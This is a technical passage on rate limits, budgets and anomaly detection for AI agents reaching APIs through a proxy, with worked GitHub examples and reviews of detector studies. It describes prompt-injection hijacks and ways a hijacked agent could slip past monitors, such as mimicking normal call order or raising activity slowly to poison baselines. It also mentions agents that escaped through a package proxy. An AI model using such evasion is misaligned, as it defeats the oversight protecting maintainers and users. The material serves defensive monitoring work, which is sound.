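Spending is harder to limit because the proxy may not know what a call costs until the service has charged for it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, includes a test of LiteLLM, a proxy for language-model APIs. LiteLLM added up the cost after each call and refused the next call once the total exceeded the cap. Spending reached between 105% and 168% of a $0.0054 cap. These percentages are large because the cap was tiny, and the same overshoot in dollars would be negligible with a $50 cap. The cost limit in *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's bills, also stops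 later calls but not the one that exceeds the cap. If a call costs at most c and k calls can run at once, total spending can exceed the cap by almost kc.

A token bucket also sets no limit on a whole task, because b + rT keeps growing with T. An issue-sorting session left running for a week could post 10 + 20 × 168 = 3,370 comments. A cap of 40 comments per session would prevent this. The operator still needs the bucket, because it counts across sessions.

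*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, similarly recommends separate caps on each call, the whole session and the number of turns, because no one cap enforces the others. A task may also span several runs. GitHub's *Cost Management* describes a tool that groups a run with the runs it starts, so an operator can see the whole job's cost.

### Several agents

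Ten issue-sorting agents with separate comment limiters can post 300 comments in the first hour, and GitHub's hourly cap of 500 wouldn't prevent it. This gap exists in grith.ai's agent proxy, whose *Rate limiting* documentation states that two concurrent sessions get separate budgets.

To limit the agents' combined total, the operator adds a second bucket that counts every comment on Hello-World, whichever agent sends it. If this bucket has a capacity of 20 and refills at 40 an hour, the proxy forwards at most 60 comments in the first hour. The proxy forwards a comment only if both the agent's bucket and the shared one have a credit, and it deducts from both in a single step. The individual limits still prevent any one agent from sending more than 30 of those 60 comments.

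The operator sets up a shared cap by leaving the agent out of the limiter's key. AWS's *Gateway rate limits* describes a gateway where the operator chooses which properties group traffic.

Giving each agent a fixed share of the limit would keep a busy agent from crowding out the others, but would waste whatever an idle agent doesn't use. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists coordinating budgets across agents, tools and tasks as an open problem.

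Shared caps matter most when agents can start other agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* warns that one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more. After three rounds there would be 40 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). With separate comment limiters, they could post 1,200 comments in the first hour, but the shared bucket would forward only 60.

### Caps in GitHub Agentic Workflows

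GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that a hijacked agent could flood maintainers with pointless issues even if it held no secrets. The agent therefore has only read access. It submits the changes it wants to a separate program, which stores them until the agent exits. Other jobs then check the stored changes and carry out those that pass. Because the complete list exists before anything changes on GitHub, the checks can limit the number of changes.

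GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives these default caps for one run:

| Action | Default maximum |
|---|---|
| Post a comment | 1 |
| Create an issue | 1 |
| Add labels | 5 calls, with up to 10 labels each |
| Assign GitHub's coding agent | 1 |
| Start another workflow | 3 |

Authors can change these numbers. The issue-triage workflow in GitHub's *Issue ops*, which handles one new issue per run, allows two comments.

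The caps limit how many actions a run can take, but a single action can publish a lot of data. By default, a new issue can have a body of 65,000 characters and ten attachments of 1 MB each. A run that may create only one issue could therefore publish more than 10 MB. GitHub lets authors lower both attachment limits or turn attachments off.

The total harm that a per-run cap allows also grows with the number of runs. If a stranger opens 100 issues, the triage workflow could run 100 times and post 200 comments. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists repeatedly creating the maximum number of issues as a threat. A workflow's author can limit how often each user triggers it. A limit of five runs an hour, for example, would hold the stranger to ten comments an hour, though a stranger with several accounts could get that allowance for each one.

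The system also limits spending on language models. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) sets default limits of 1,000 credits ($10) per run and 5,000 credits ($50) per workflow over any 24 hours. The daily check doesn't apply to some runs, including those a person starts by hand or with a command in a comment, because GitHub doesn't want to block deliberate requests. A workflow can therefore spend more than $50 in a day. For example, seven such runs could cost $70 without any of them exceeding the limit for a single run.

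### Reserving the budget before each call

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a ledger that can prevent a budget from overrunning. It belongs to a gateway that handles all of an agent's model and tool calls. The ledger counts language-model tokens, not requests to upstream APIs, but a proxy could use the same method for records or money. Each model call has four stages:

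1. **Reserve.** The gateway calculates the most tokens the call could use, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the output. It sets that amount aside, or refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records the call and sends it. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place.
3. **Settle.** The gateway charges the actual use and returns the rest to the budget.
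4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result before giving it to the agent.

The total budget always equals the tokens already used, plus those reserved, plus those still available. A call can't use more than its reservation, so the tokens used can't exceed the budget. A proxy could likewise reserve 30 records before requesting a page of issues, and return 18 to the budget if the page contained only 12.

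The system divides each task into subtasks and gives each subtask a single budget, which retrying can't renew. It holds back 10% of the total for resuming interrupted subtasks, with at most three attempts per run.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, after fitting the budgets on 354 other tasks. They compared it with an agent that followed the same subtasks without the ledger or the other controls. The attacks inserted long texts into the conversation, enlarged a tool's response or returned false timeout errors. These are the results at the strongest setting of each attack, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash:

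| Attack | Average tokens without the system | Average tokens with it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Up to four inserted texts of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
| One tool response with 512 KiB added | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, token use on the enlarged response fell similarly, from about 720,000 to 186,000. The differences of 3 and 5 points amount to only four to six tasks and could be due to chance.

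The large saving is convincing, but the ledger may not account for all of it. The system also limits the size of tool responses and shortens the conversation between subtasks, and the comparison agent did neither. The experiment didn't include a simple cap on tokens per task, so we can't tell whether the more elaborate design works better than one. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the guarantee assumes that the agent can't bypass the gateway and that the token counts are accurate.

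The experiment also shows how a budget can help an attacker interrupt a task. Under attack, the agent completed 55–64% of tasks with the reserve for interrupted subtasks, but only 21–31% without it. An attacker who can't run up a bill may still exhaust the budget. On GitHub, a stranger could provoke the agent into posting ten pointless comments, leaving none for genuine bug reports. Adding a cap of two comments per issue would make this harder, though the stranger could file more issues.

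### Choosing a limit

An operator can choose a limit in five steps:

1. Estimate the worst harm, h, of each kind of permitted request. Forbid any request that would be unacceptable even once, or require approval for it.
2. Decide on the largest acceptable loss, L, and the longest time, T, that the agent might run before somebody stops it. The limiter may forward at most L/h requests in that time.
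3. Measure the largest burst, the busiest hour and the total per task in harmless trial runs.
4. Set the capacity from the largest burst and the refill rate from the busiest hour, with some margin. Check that b + rT is no more than L/h.
5. Add a total for each session, a shared cap if several agents do the same work, and byte or money budgets where a request count misses the harm.

The third step needs more than a few runs. For spending limits, GitHub suggests using the highest of the recent runs as a conservative cap, and its sample command fetches the last five. If all runs are alike, the next one has a one-in-six chance of being the highest of the six, so the cap could interrupt up to a sixth of ordinary runs. With 99 earlier runs, the chance falls to one in a hundred. Chen and colleagues instead start from a value that covers 95% of their training tasks, adjust it using tasks left out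 of the fit, and add a 2% margin.

Suppose the maintainer's trials needed at most 8 comments in a burst and 17 in the busiest hour. The agent runs unattended for eight hours overnight, and the maintainer could tolerate deleting 200 unwanted comments in the morning. A capacity of 10 and a refill of 20 an hour cover the work and allow at most 170 comments overnight.

After a major release, the agent might need to post 50 comments an hour. A refill rate of 50 would allow 10 + 50 × 8 = 410 comments overnight, more than twice the acceptable loss, so the maintainer shouldn't simply raise the limit. Checking the agent every three hours would reduce the possible loss to 160 comments. The maintainer could also approve any comments beyond the usual allowance, or restrict the agent to a few prepared questions so that each unwanted comment does less harm. If none of these is practical, the maintainer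 should keep the lower limit and let the remaining reports wait.

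## Signals and baselines for detecting unusual traffic

Harmful traffic can stay within every rule and limit. Suppose the issue-sorting agent usually posts 5 comments an hour and one night posts 18 in an hour. The comment limiter permits all 18, whether Hello-World has just had a busy release or a stranger has hijacked the agent through an issue.

Anomaly detection compares new traffic with a baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal traffic, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a chosen threshold. It can detect attacks without a prior description of them, but only if they differ measurably from normal behaviour. Kruegel and Vigna (2003) state this assumption explicitly in *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*.

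### One log record

The raw material is the proxy's log. After forwarding a comment on issue 1347, the example's proxy might write this record:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T02:03:12Z",
  "user": "octocat",
  "agent": "issue-sorter",
  "session": "sandbox-4821",
  "method": "POST",
  "host": "api.github.com",
  "path": "/repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347/comments",
  "rule": 3,
  "decision": "allowed",
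  "status": 201,
  "bytes_out": 40,
  "bytes_in": 1824
}
```

Status 201 means that GitHub created the comment. The last two fields give the sizes of the request body and the response body.

Many products record less than this. A sample connection record from NVIDIA's OpenShell contains the time, the decision and the message "CONNECT allowed api.github.com:443". OpenShell logs the method and path of HTTP requests in separate records. Another credential-adding proxy, whose source code is on docs.rs, has log fields for the path and status, but one function that logs allowed requests leaves both empty. An operator should check real records before choosing signals.

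According to Permit's *Security* page, its proxy may also drop log events when the system that collects them falls behind. Losses are most likely during heavy traffic, when accurate counts matter most for detection.

### Seven signals

One record rarely shows anything unusual. The signals come from grouping records by agent and by hour or session.

| Signal | How to calculate it | Misuse it can reveal |
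|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per minute or hour | Many calls that are harmless one at a time |
| First use of an endpoint | A method and path pattern new to this agent | One irreversible call, or a new webhook that reaches another system |
| Mix of methods | The shares of GET, POST, DELETE and so on | Many calls that change or delete data |
| Bytes in each direction | Total sent and total received | Sent: private content in an ordinary call. Received: bulk copying |
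| Errors and refusals | The share of requests that GitHub or the proxy rejects | Failed attempts at any of the four kinds |
| Order of calls | Which request follows which | Private content sent soon after the agent read it, or many writes in a row |
| Distinct records touched | Different issues, files or customers in paths and responses | Many calls that together copy or alter a whole collection |

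Of these signals, only first use of an endpoint has much chance of stopping an irreversible call, and only if the proxy checks it before forwarding the request. The operator also has to define each root field of a GraphQL API such as Railway's, and each MCP tool, as a separate endpoint. Google's Agent Gateway logs the MCP method and tool name, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway*.

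The issue-sorting agent's rules already refuse every unfamiliar endpoint, so an attempt to create a webhook appears in the log as a refusal. A single refusal may be worth an alarm because this agent's ordinary work should cause very few.

### Signals that fit the job

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises operators to choose signals by type of agent. For a customer-support agent, it suggests the volume of outgoing email and how often the agent retrieves data across customers. A coding agent's signals might be its rate of commits (saved code changes) and the commands it runs, and a data-analysis agent's might be its query volume and how often it combines tables. This approach is sound because a threshold loose enough for a data-analysis agent would miss almost anything an agent that sorts issues could do. But the guidance includes no measurements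 to support it, and a proxy can't observe every signal on the list because it has no record of commands that run entirely inside the sandbox.

GitLab gives a more concrete list for a package proxy, the kind of service through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Normal traffic there is monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. GitLab suggests an alarm for each of these departures from the pattern:

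- a connection that remains open unusually long
- large outgoing transfers
- repeated requests for nonexistent packages
- any use of an administrative path.

The administrative path needs no baseline. For the other three, the operator has to define "long", "large" or "repeated" based on normal traffic. GitLab drew up the list in response to one incident and reports no test of it.

### Building and updating a baseline

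To build a baseline for comments, the operator counts them in each hour that the agent runs and calculates the mean and the variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance. If the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, the standard deviation is also 5, so an hour with 18 comments is (18 − 5)/5 = 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Other signals need other summaries, such as a list of known endpoints or the usual share of each method.

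AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends building each agent's baseline from two to four weeks of data. The operator should then update the baseline over a rolling window, weekly if developers are still changing the agent and monthly or longer if it is stable. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

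A simple alternative to a window is to give each new day a fixed weight α:

```
new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × today's mean
```

If α is 0.1 and the agent goes from a mean of 5 comments an hour to 10, the baseline rises to 7.6 after a week and 8.9 after two. The maintainer wants this adjustment if the project has become more popular, but if someone has hijacked the agent, the attack gradually becomes part of the baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in security logs, lists this "baseline normalisation" among the weaknesses of traditional machine learning, along with drift in normal behaviour.

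The operator can leave any hour that raised an alarm out of the baseline update until somebody has examined it. That doesn't catch an attacker who increases the rate so slowly that no hour raises an alarm. Comparing the current baseline with the original every month would reveal the accumulated change, though not its cause. AWS suggests correlating anomalies with deployments, which helps explain a sudden change after a new release.

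### New and changed agents

Apigee, Google's API management product, includes a detector that learns from traffic volume, error rates, request sizes, response delays and callers' locations. Google Cloud recommends at least 2 weeks of past traffic and says 12 weeks give more accurate results. The detector starts reporting anomalies within 6 hours of a customer opting in, but Google Cloud advises new customers to be cautious about acting on them until the detector has 12 weeks of data.

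Over 12 weeks, the operator might switch to a newer model, edit the agent's instructions or add a tool, and any of these can change the traffic. For example, a new model might read an issue's earlier comments before replying, which would double the number of GET requests without any misuse. The old baseline would then no longer match the agent's normal traffic. The issue-sorting agent also runs for only eight hours a night, so two weeks of data cover 112 hours, too few to measure how often a one-in-a-thousand hour occurs.

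According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a reference page, no published study has established how long the training period should be for different kinds of agent.

In the meantime, an operator can run the new version on old issues in a test repository and use that traffic as a provisional baseline. Fixed thresholds also help because they work from the first day. Apigee has several, including one for a high error rate over 24 hours and one for many 403 refusals. The proxy's own rules and rate limits need no training either, so the operator can start with strict ones and loosen them as evidence accumulates.

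Another drawback of Apigee's detector is that it keeps its baseline for a whole environment, which may contain many APIs, and flags the IP address that contributed to an anomaly. If a company's agents all reach its API through one credential-holding proxy, their requests may come from the same address, so the detector could flag the proxy without identifying the agent. A per-agent baseline has to be built from the proxy's own log.

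### Baselines for the agent, the user and the organisation

At the [un]prompted conference in March 2026, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang presented a way of combining baselines. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* identifies them as security data scientists at Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform runs agents for other companies. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a written summary of the talk, their detector compares each session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation.

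Suppose the issue-sorting agent normally reads 30 issues per session but reads 400 in this one. The session scores high against the agent's baseline. It scores low against the user's baseline if the maintainer often runs jobs that read hundreds of issues, and it may also score low against the organisation's baseline if the company is cleaning up all its repositories this week. The combined score is then much lower than the score from the agent's baseline alone, so more urgent alerts can be reviewed first.

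The speakers found the agent's baseline especially useful because an agent's job is narrower and more predictable than a person's behaviour, so there are fewer false alarms. That is plausible for an issue sorter but less so for a general office assistant. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* goes further and calls a deviation at all three levels almost impossible by chance. Three independent deviations with a 1% chance each would coincide one time in a million, but these aren't independent, because the same session counts towards all three and one large but legitimate job can raise every score at once.

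Salesforce's detector uses simple signals, such as the number of database calls in a session, the share of the data it accessed and how rarely agents use the fields it read. The team tried scoring the complexity of each query, expecting attackers to write complicated ones, but dropped the idea because the agents write the queries themselves. Early logs didn't link each event to both a user and an agent, so the team couldn't have built the separate baselines from them. The team expects about 14 days of noisy results from each new agent.

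Agentforce handles about 1.8 million prompts a day, and the detector produces fewer than 30 alerts for people to investigate. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a related proof of concept that compares agents with one another. It calculates more than 30 features for each agent and uses k-means clustering to group similar agents. An agent far from the centre of every group is unusual. This could help with a new agent that lacks a long history, but only if the organisation runs other agents that do similar work.

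### Setting a threshold for comments

Whether 18 comments in an hour should raise an alarm depends on how much the hourly count normally varies. The simplest model, the Poisson distribution, assumes that comments occur independently at a constant average rate. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly k comments is:

```
P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!
```

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so here both are 5. The probability of a count of 18 or more is about 0.0000054. If the detector checks once for every hour the agent runs, it would raise a false alarm about once in 21 years of running time.

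Now suppose the mean is still 5 but the measured variance is 25. The negative binomial distribution can represent this. It has two settings, which follow from the mean μ and the variance σ²:

```
r = μ² / (σ² − μ) = 25 / 20 = 1.25
p = μ / σ² = 5 / 25 = 0.2

P(0) = p^r
P(k) = P(k − 1) × (k − 1 + r) / k × (1 − p)
```

| Model | Mean | Variance | Chance of 18 or more | One false alarm in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
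| Poisson | 5 | 5 | 0.00054% | 21 years |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 25 | 2.9% | 35 hours |

The same 18 comments are thus either astonishing or fairly ordinary, although the average hour is identical.

Agent traffic is more likely to resemble the negative binomial case because it comes in bursts. Bug reports cluster after a release, and the agent works through a batch and then waits, so one hour may have 15 comments and the next none. A failed request can also cause several retries. The negative binomial distribution arises when the average rate varies from hour to hour in a particular way, and its variance is the Poisson variance plus the variance of that rate. Here, chance within the hour contributes 5 to the variance, and the difference between busy and quiet hours contributes 20.

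Choosing the wrong model gives a badly wrong threshold. If the maintainer accepts about one false alarm per 168 hours of running time, the Poisson model sets the threshold at 12 comments an hour. That threshold would raise an alarm every ten hours with the more variable traffic. The negative binomial model sets it at 26. But the comment limiter never forwards more than 30 comments in an hour, so an alarm based on the hourly count would add very little protection beyond the limit.

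A better signal would account for workload by comparing the number of comments the agent posts with the number of issues it reads. When many people report bugs, both should rise, so the ratio may stay fairly steady. Eighteen comments would be consistent with a busy night if the agent had read 40 issues, but would need an explanation if it had read only one.

### Detecting an unusual order of calls

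A detector can also learn which call usually follows which. Security researchers applied this idea to operating systems in the 1990s. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as open files or send data. A detector can record the short sequences of system calls that occur in normal use and flag unfamiliar ones. Kruegel and Vigna cite Forrest's 1996 work on UNIX programs as an example.

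For the issue-sorting agent, the detector can count what happens after each comment. Suppose the training log contains 200 comments that another call follows:

| Next call | Times observed | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | 140 | 69.1% |
| Add a label | 56 | 27.9% |
| List the issues | 4 | 2.5% |
| Post another comment | 0 | 0.5% |

The estimates add one to every count so that a call missing from the training data doesn't get a probability of zero. Posting a second comment right after the first therefore gets a probability of 1/204, or about 0.5%. Four comments in a row contain three such steps, with a combined probability of about one in 8.5 million. If the 18 comments came one after another, this detector would flag them long before the hourly count looked unusual. The detector would find nothing unusual, though, if the agent had read an issue before each comment.

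A hijacked agent can therefore evade it by reading an issue before every harmful comment, which uses only some of its allowance for reads. Detectors based on system-call sequences drew similar criticism, and Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003) responded in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* by also modelling the arguments passed to each call. *From Noise to Signal* cites later research on such mimicry attacks, which avoid detection by closely resembling harmless activity.

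Sequence models also have a practical problem with language models, because an agent may do the same job in a different order each time or send several requests at once, so a short training log will omit many harmless sequences. Research on the approach continues, however. Optimizely's *Beyond evals* points to Trajectory Guard, a January 2026 paper on detecting abnormal runs in an agent's sequence of tool calls. *MINES* (2025) instead infers invariants for web APIs, which are conditions that always hold in normal traffic. For the issue sorter, one invariant might be that it never comments on an issue it hasn't read in the same session.

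### Detecting unusual contents

A detector has to examine a request's contents to distinguish a helpful comment from one that quotes a private file, because counts and sequences can't separate the two. Kruegel and Vigna's system was, as far as they knew, the first anomaly detector built specifically for web attacks. It analyzed the parameters in successful GET requests and kept a separate profile, combining six models, for each program on the server. A proxy could similarly keep a profile for each endpoint.

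| Model | What it learns | Example of an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The mean and variance of a value's length | A parameter hundreds of characters longer than usual |
| Character distribution | How unevenly characters occur, whichever characters they are | Encoded or random data |
| Structure | A pattern that fits the normal values | Repeated dots and slashes in a file name |
| Fixed values | Whether a parameter takes only a few values | A label nobody has used before |
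| Presence | Which parameters occur together | A missing or additional parameter |
| Order | Which parameter comes before which | Two parameters the other way round |

The length model needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a value of length l, it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a deviation at least that large:

```
p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²
```

If the agent's comments average 120 characters with a standard deviation of 40, the bound for a comment of 200 characters is 1600/80², or 25%. For a comment of 1,800 characters, it is 0.06%. The bound is very loose. For the hour with 18 comments, it would be 25/13², or about 15%, while the negative binomial model gives 2.9%. Kruegel and Vigna accepted this looseness because it means that only obvious outliers raise an alarm.

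The character model sorts character frequencies from highest to lowest and ignores which character each one belongs to. In a 600-character comment in ordinary English, the most frequent character, the space, might occur 102 times, or 17% of the total. Base64, a common way of encoding files as text, uses 64 characters about equally often, so the most frequent might occur only 18 times in the same length. A chi-squared test divides the squared difference between the observed and expected counts by the expected count, which gives (18 − 102)²/102 = 69 for the most frequent character alone. In the six-part test that the system used, normal text has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a total above 20.5.

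But a private document in plain English would have much the same distribution as a normal comment. A simple cipher that replaces each letter with another wouldn't change this, because the sorted frequencies stay the same.

In Kruegel and Vigna's system, each model returns a probability p, and the anomaly score is the sum of w × (1 − p) over the models, where w is each model's weight. The system trained on the first 1,000 queries to each program and set the threshold 10% above the highest score in that period. Kruegel and Vigna tested it on logs from Google and two universities. On the log from the Technical University of Vienna, it detected all eleven attacks they had inserted, and in a separate set-up it detected the Code Red worm. No single model detected every attack, which supports combining several.

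Assuming the logs contained no real attacks, between 0.02% and 0.07% of queries raised false alarms. That meant fewer than two alarms a day in Vienna and almost 5,000 at Google. Robertson, Vigna and colleagues acknowledge in *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks* (2006) that such detectors are known for raising many false alarms and give little information about the type of attack.

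These results support using the method against the attacks it was designed to detect, mostly malformed input that exploited faulty programs. An agent's misuse, however, usually consists of valid requests. The issue sorter's rules already fix the labels, the fields and the maximum length, so of the six models only length and character distribution would add much. They might detect a long or encoded file in a comment, but probably not two sentences copied from a file.

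### Comparing the declared task over time

A proxy's log records an agent's requests but doesn't reliably show what the agent is supposed to be doing. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates detectors that use explicit signals, such as counts and sequences, from those that interpret an agent's behaviour in light of its task. Permit's proxy asks the agent to declare its task, which is a small step towards the second approach.

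Permit's gateway has an optional feature that requires an agent to describe its task in exactly twelve distinct words before its first request in a session. An issue-sorting agent might declare "read new bug reports, ask reporters for missing details, add suitable labels". The gateway builds a baseline from successive declarations and blocks the session if they change sharply, since that may mean someone has hijacked or steered the agent.

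A language model may describe the same job differently tomorrow, perhaps as "sort open GitHub issues by type, request information where reports are incomplete". The two declarations share only the word "reports", so a useful check must compare their meaning. A hijacked agent could also repeat its old description. In a reply on Product Hunt, Permit says it doesn't trust the agent to tell the truth and relies on the pattern of its answers, which should change when the agent's intent does. The reply includes no data to support this.

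Another weakness is that the agent declares its task before it starts work, so the declaration can't reflect an instruction that the agent later reads in an issue unless the agent registers again. Permit's separate gateway for MCP tools addresses this gap. According to *Advanced Features*, the gateway compares the tools and data an agent said it would use with the calls it then makes, and flags differences for review.

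The evidence for the approach is Permit's own demonstration in *The Agent's Alibi*. A user asks an agent to list issues in Linear, an issue tracker, and one issue contains instructions to list users and send them to a "compliance verification endpoint". This attack is easy to detect because the injected task needs different tools from the original one. If instructions in an issue lead the GitHub agent to include private text in an otherwise normal comment, the agent's declared task and the calls it makes can both stay the same.

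## How accurate detection is, and the cost of false alarms

One staged attack, like the one in Permit's demonstration, is weak evidence of how a detector would perform in everyday use. To measure that, researchers run the detector on many sessions they already know to be harmless or attacked, and count its mistakes.

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

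Suppose three attacked sessions score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. The attacked session scores higher than the harmless one in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 6 catches two of the three attacks with no false alarms, while lowering it to 3 catches all three but also flags one of the two harmless sessions.

### An experiment on recorded tool calls

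*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors on records of agents calling tools, mainly from the public benchmark RAS-Eval. Its 80 tasks include managing files, querying databases and searching the web. The data contain 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In each attack, an adversary changes the arguments the agent sends to a tool, the tool's response, or both. About 82% of the attacks change both.

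Zavrak gave the detectors metadata and content from each call. The metadata were the tool's name, a short hash of the arguments and the length of the response. The content was the text of the arguments and the response, which a small language model turned into 768 numbers representing its meaning.

Some of the detectors were graph neural networks, which treat each call as a point and link it to the calls before and after it. They also link two calls when the second reuses text from the first one's response. The other detectors pooled the numbers from all the calls in a session and ignored their order. One of these was XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

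Zavrak trained the detector on 70% of the tasks, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUROC from metadata was 0.640. When he instead divided the sessions at random, so that the same task could occur in both training and testing, it was 0.898. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector had apparently learned to recognise tasks instead of attacks. The lower figure is the relevant one for the issue-sorting agent, because it does the same job every night and recognising the task can't help a detector tell a normal night from an attack.

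With the arguments and responses, the detectors did much better on the separate test tasks:

| Detector using content | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Simple neural network, no graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

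GraphSAGE had reached only 0.640 with metadata, so the text accounts for nearly all of its improvement. The simple network came close without the links between calls, so those links added little. AUROC isn't enough to choose a detector. In the table, random forest and XGBoost have almost the same AUROC, but at the thresholds Zavrak used, random forest raised more than twice as many false alarms.

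Recall depended heavily on what the attacker had changed. In one run with GraphSAGE, it was 86.9% for attacks on both arguments and responses, 81.8% for responses alone, and 36.8% for arguments alone. The last figure is based on only 57 sessions, of which the detector caught 21. A plausible explanation for the low recall is that replacing one file path with another barely changes the meaning of the text. Argument-only attacks are also the most similar to an ordinary call with the wrong recipient, where a single value differs from a legitimate request.

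The results were much weaker on ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks. The best AUROC there was 0.784. XGBoost caught 64.3% of the attacks and flagged 27.4% of the harmless sessions.

Even the stronger results may not hold for a working proxy. Both datasets are research benchmarks. All the RAS-Eval attacks targeted one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a detector that reads content may partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak's detectors also classify a session only after it has ended, which is too late to block any of its calls. They work on structured records of tool calls, which a proxy would have to reconstruct from raw HTTP. Reconstruction is easy for a comment on issue 1347, where the path identifies the issue and the body contains the text, but harder for an unfamiliar API. The experiment is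 therefore better evidence of which information a detector needs than of how accurate it would be in use.

### A proxy that cannot read the bodies

A proxy in passthrough mode has even less information than Zavrak's metadata detectors, because it can't identify which function the agent called. A proxy that intercepts TLS but logs only methods, paths and sizes has roughly as much information as those detectors. To detect misuse from content, the proxy has to analyse the bodies as they pass or store them for later analysis, and stored bodies may contain private data that also need protection.

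*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) shows how detection can go wrong when it doesn't use content. An agent that looks up a stored deadline and emails it to its team performs the same operations as a hijacked agent that looks up a stored secret and emails it to an attacker, and only the recipient's address differs. In tests with 13 language models, a detector that used the operations but not the address flagged 41.2% of harmless sessions.

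Detectors that use only metadata can perform better than this on some data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained three detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions. The detectors used tool names, call order, argument counts and response lengths, but none of the text. Their AUROC ranged from 0.830 to 0.936, far above Zavrak's 0.640.

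But on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, the same three detectors scored between 0.473 and 0.513, no better than guessing. When Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDojo itself, their scores rose to between 0.741 and 0.840. Metadata therefore contain some useful information, but a detector trained in one setting may be useless in another.

Reading the text didn't solve this problem either. A detector that read everything scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 when applied to AgentDojo. Trained within AgentDojo, it reached 0.996, but five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions there and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector needs to learn little more than those phrases. Some of the advantage Zavrak measured for content may come from similar regularities in how the benchmark's creators produced the attacks.

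New tools also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name during the test, as if all the tools were new, their sequence detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. They largely prevented this by replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, which kept the rate between 5% and 7%. The issue-sorting agent has only four permitted kinds of request, so the problem wouldn't arise unless the maintainer added another. An agent that gains tools every month could trigger many false alarms after each update.

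### Learning from normal sessions only

Zavrak's detectors learn from labelled attacks, which most operators don't have for their own agents. With only a tenth of the labels, one network's AUROC on RAS-Eval fell from 0.944 to 0.800. Other detectors don't need examples of attacks because they learn only what normal sessions look like.

TraceAegis, which Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe, needs only the tool names, inputs, outputs and order of calls that a gateway can log. It works in three steps:

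1. It finds short sequences of calls that recur in normal sessions.
2. A language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
3. It flags a new session if a sequence is unfamiliar. If the sequence is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions hold.

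For the issue-sorting agent, such a rule might require a request for the version number to follow an issue that doesn't mention one, a condition that a count of requests can't express.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. With the two best language models, recall was between 93% and 97%. The researchers don't report a false-positive rate, but their precision figures imply that the system flagged about 3% to 8% of the harmless test sessions. In an exercise at a technology company, the system also caught 132 of 140 altered call sequences, but the published results don't include the number of false alarms.

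The two simulated agents follow fixed workflows, which makes abnormal sessions easier to recognise. The operator also needs enough known-normal sessions for each job. The issue-sorting agent's job is narrow enough for this to be realistic.

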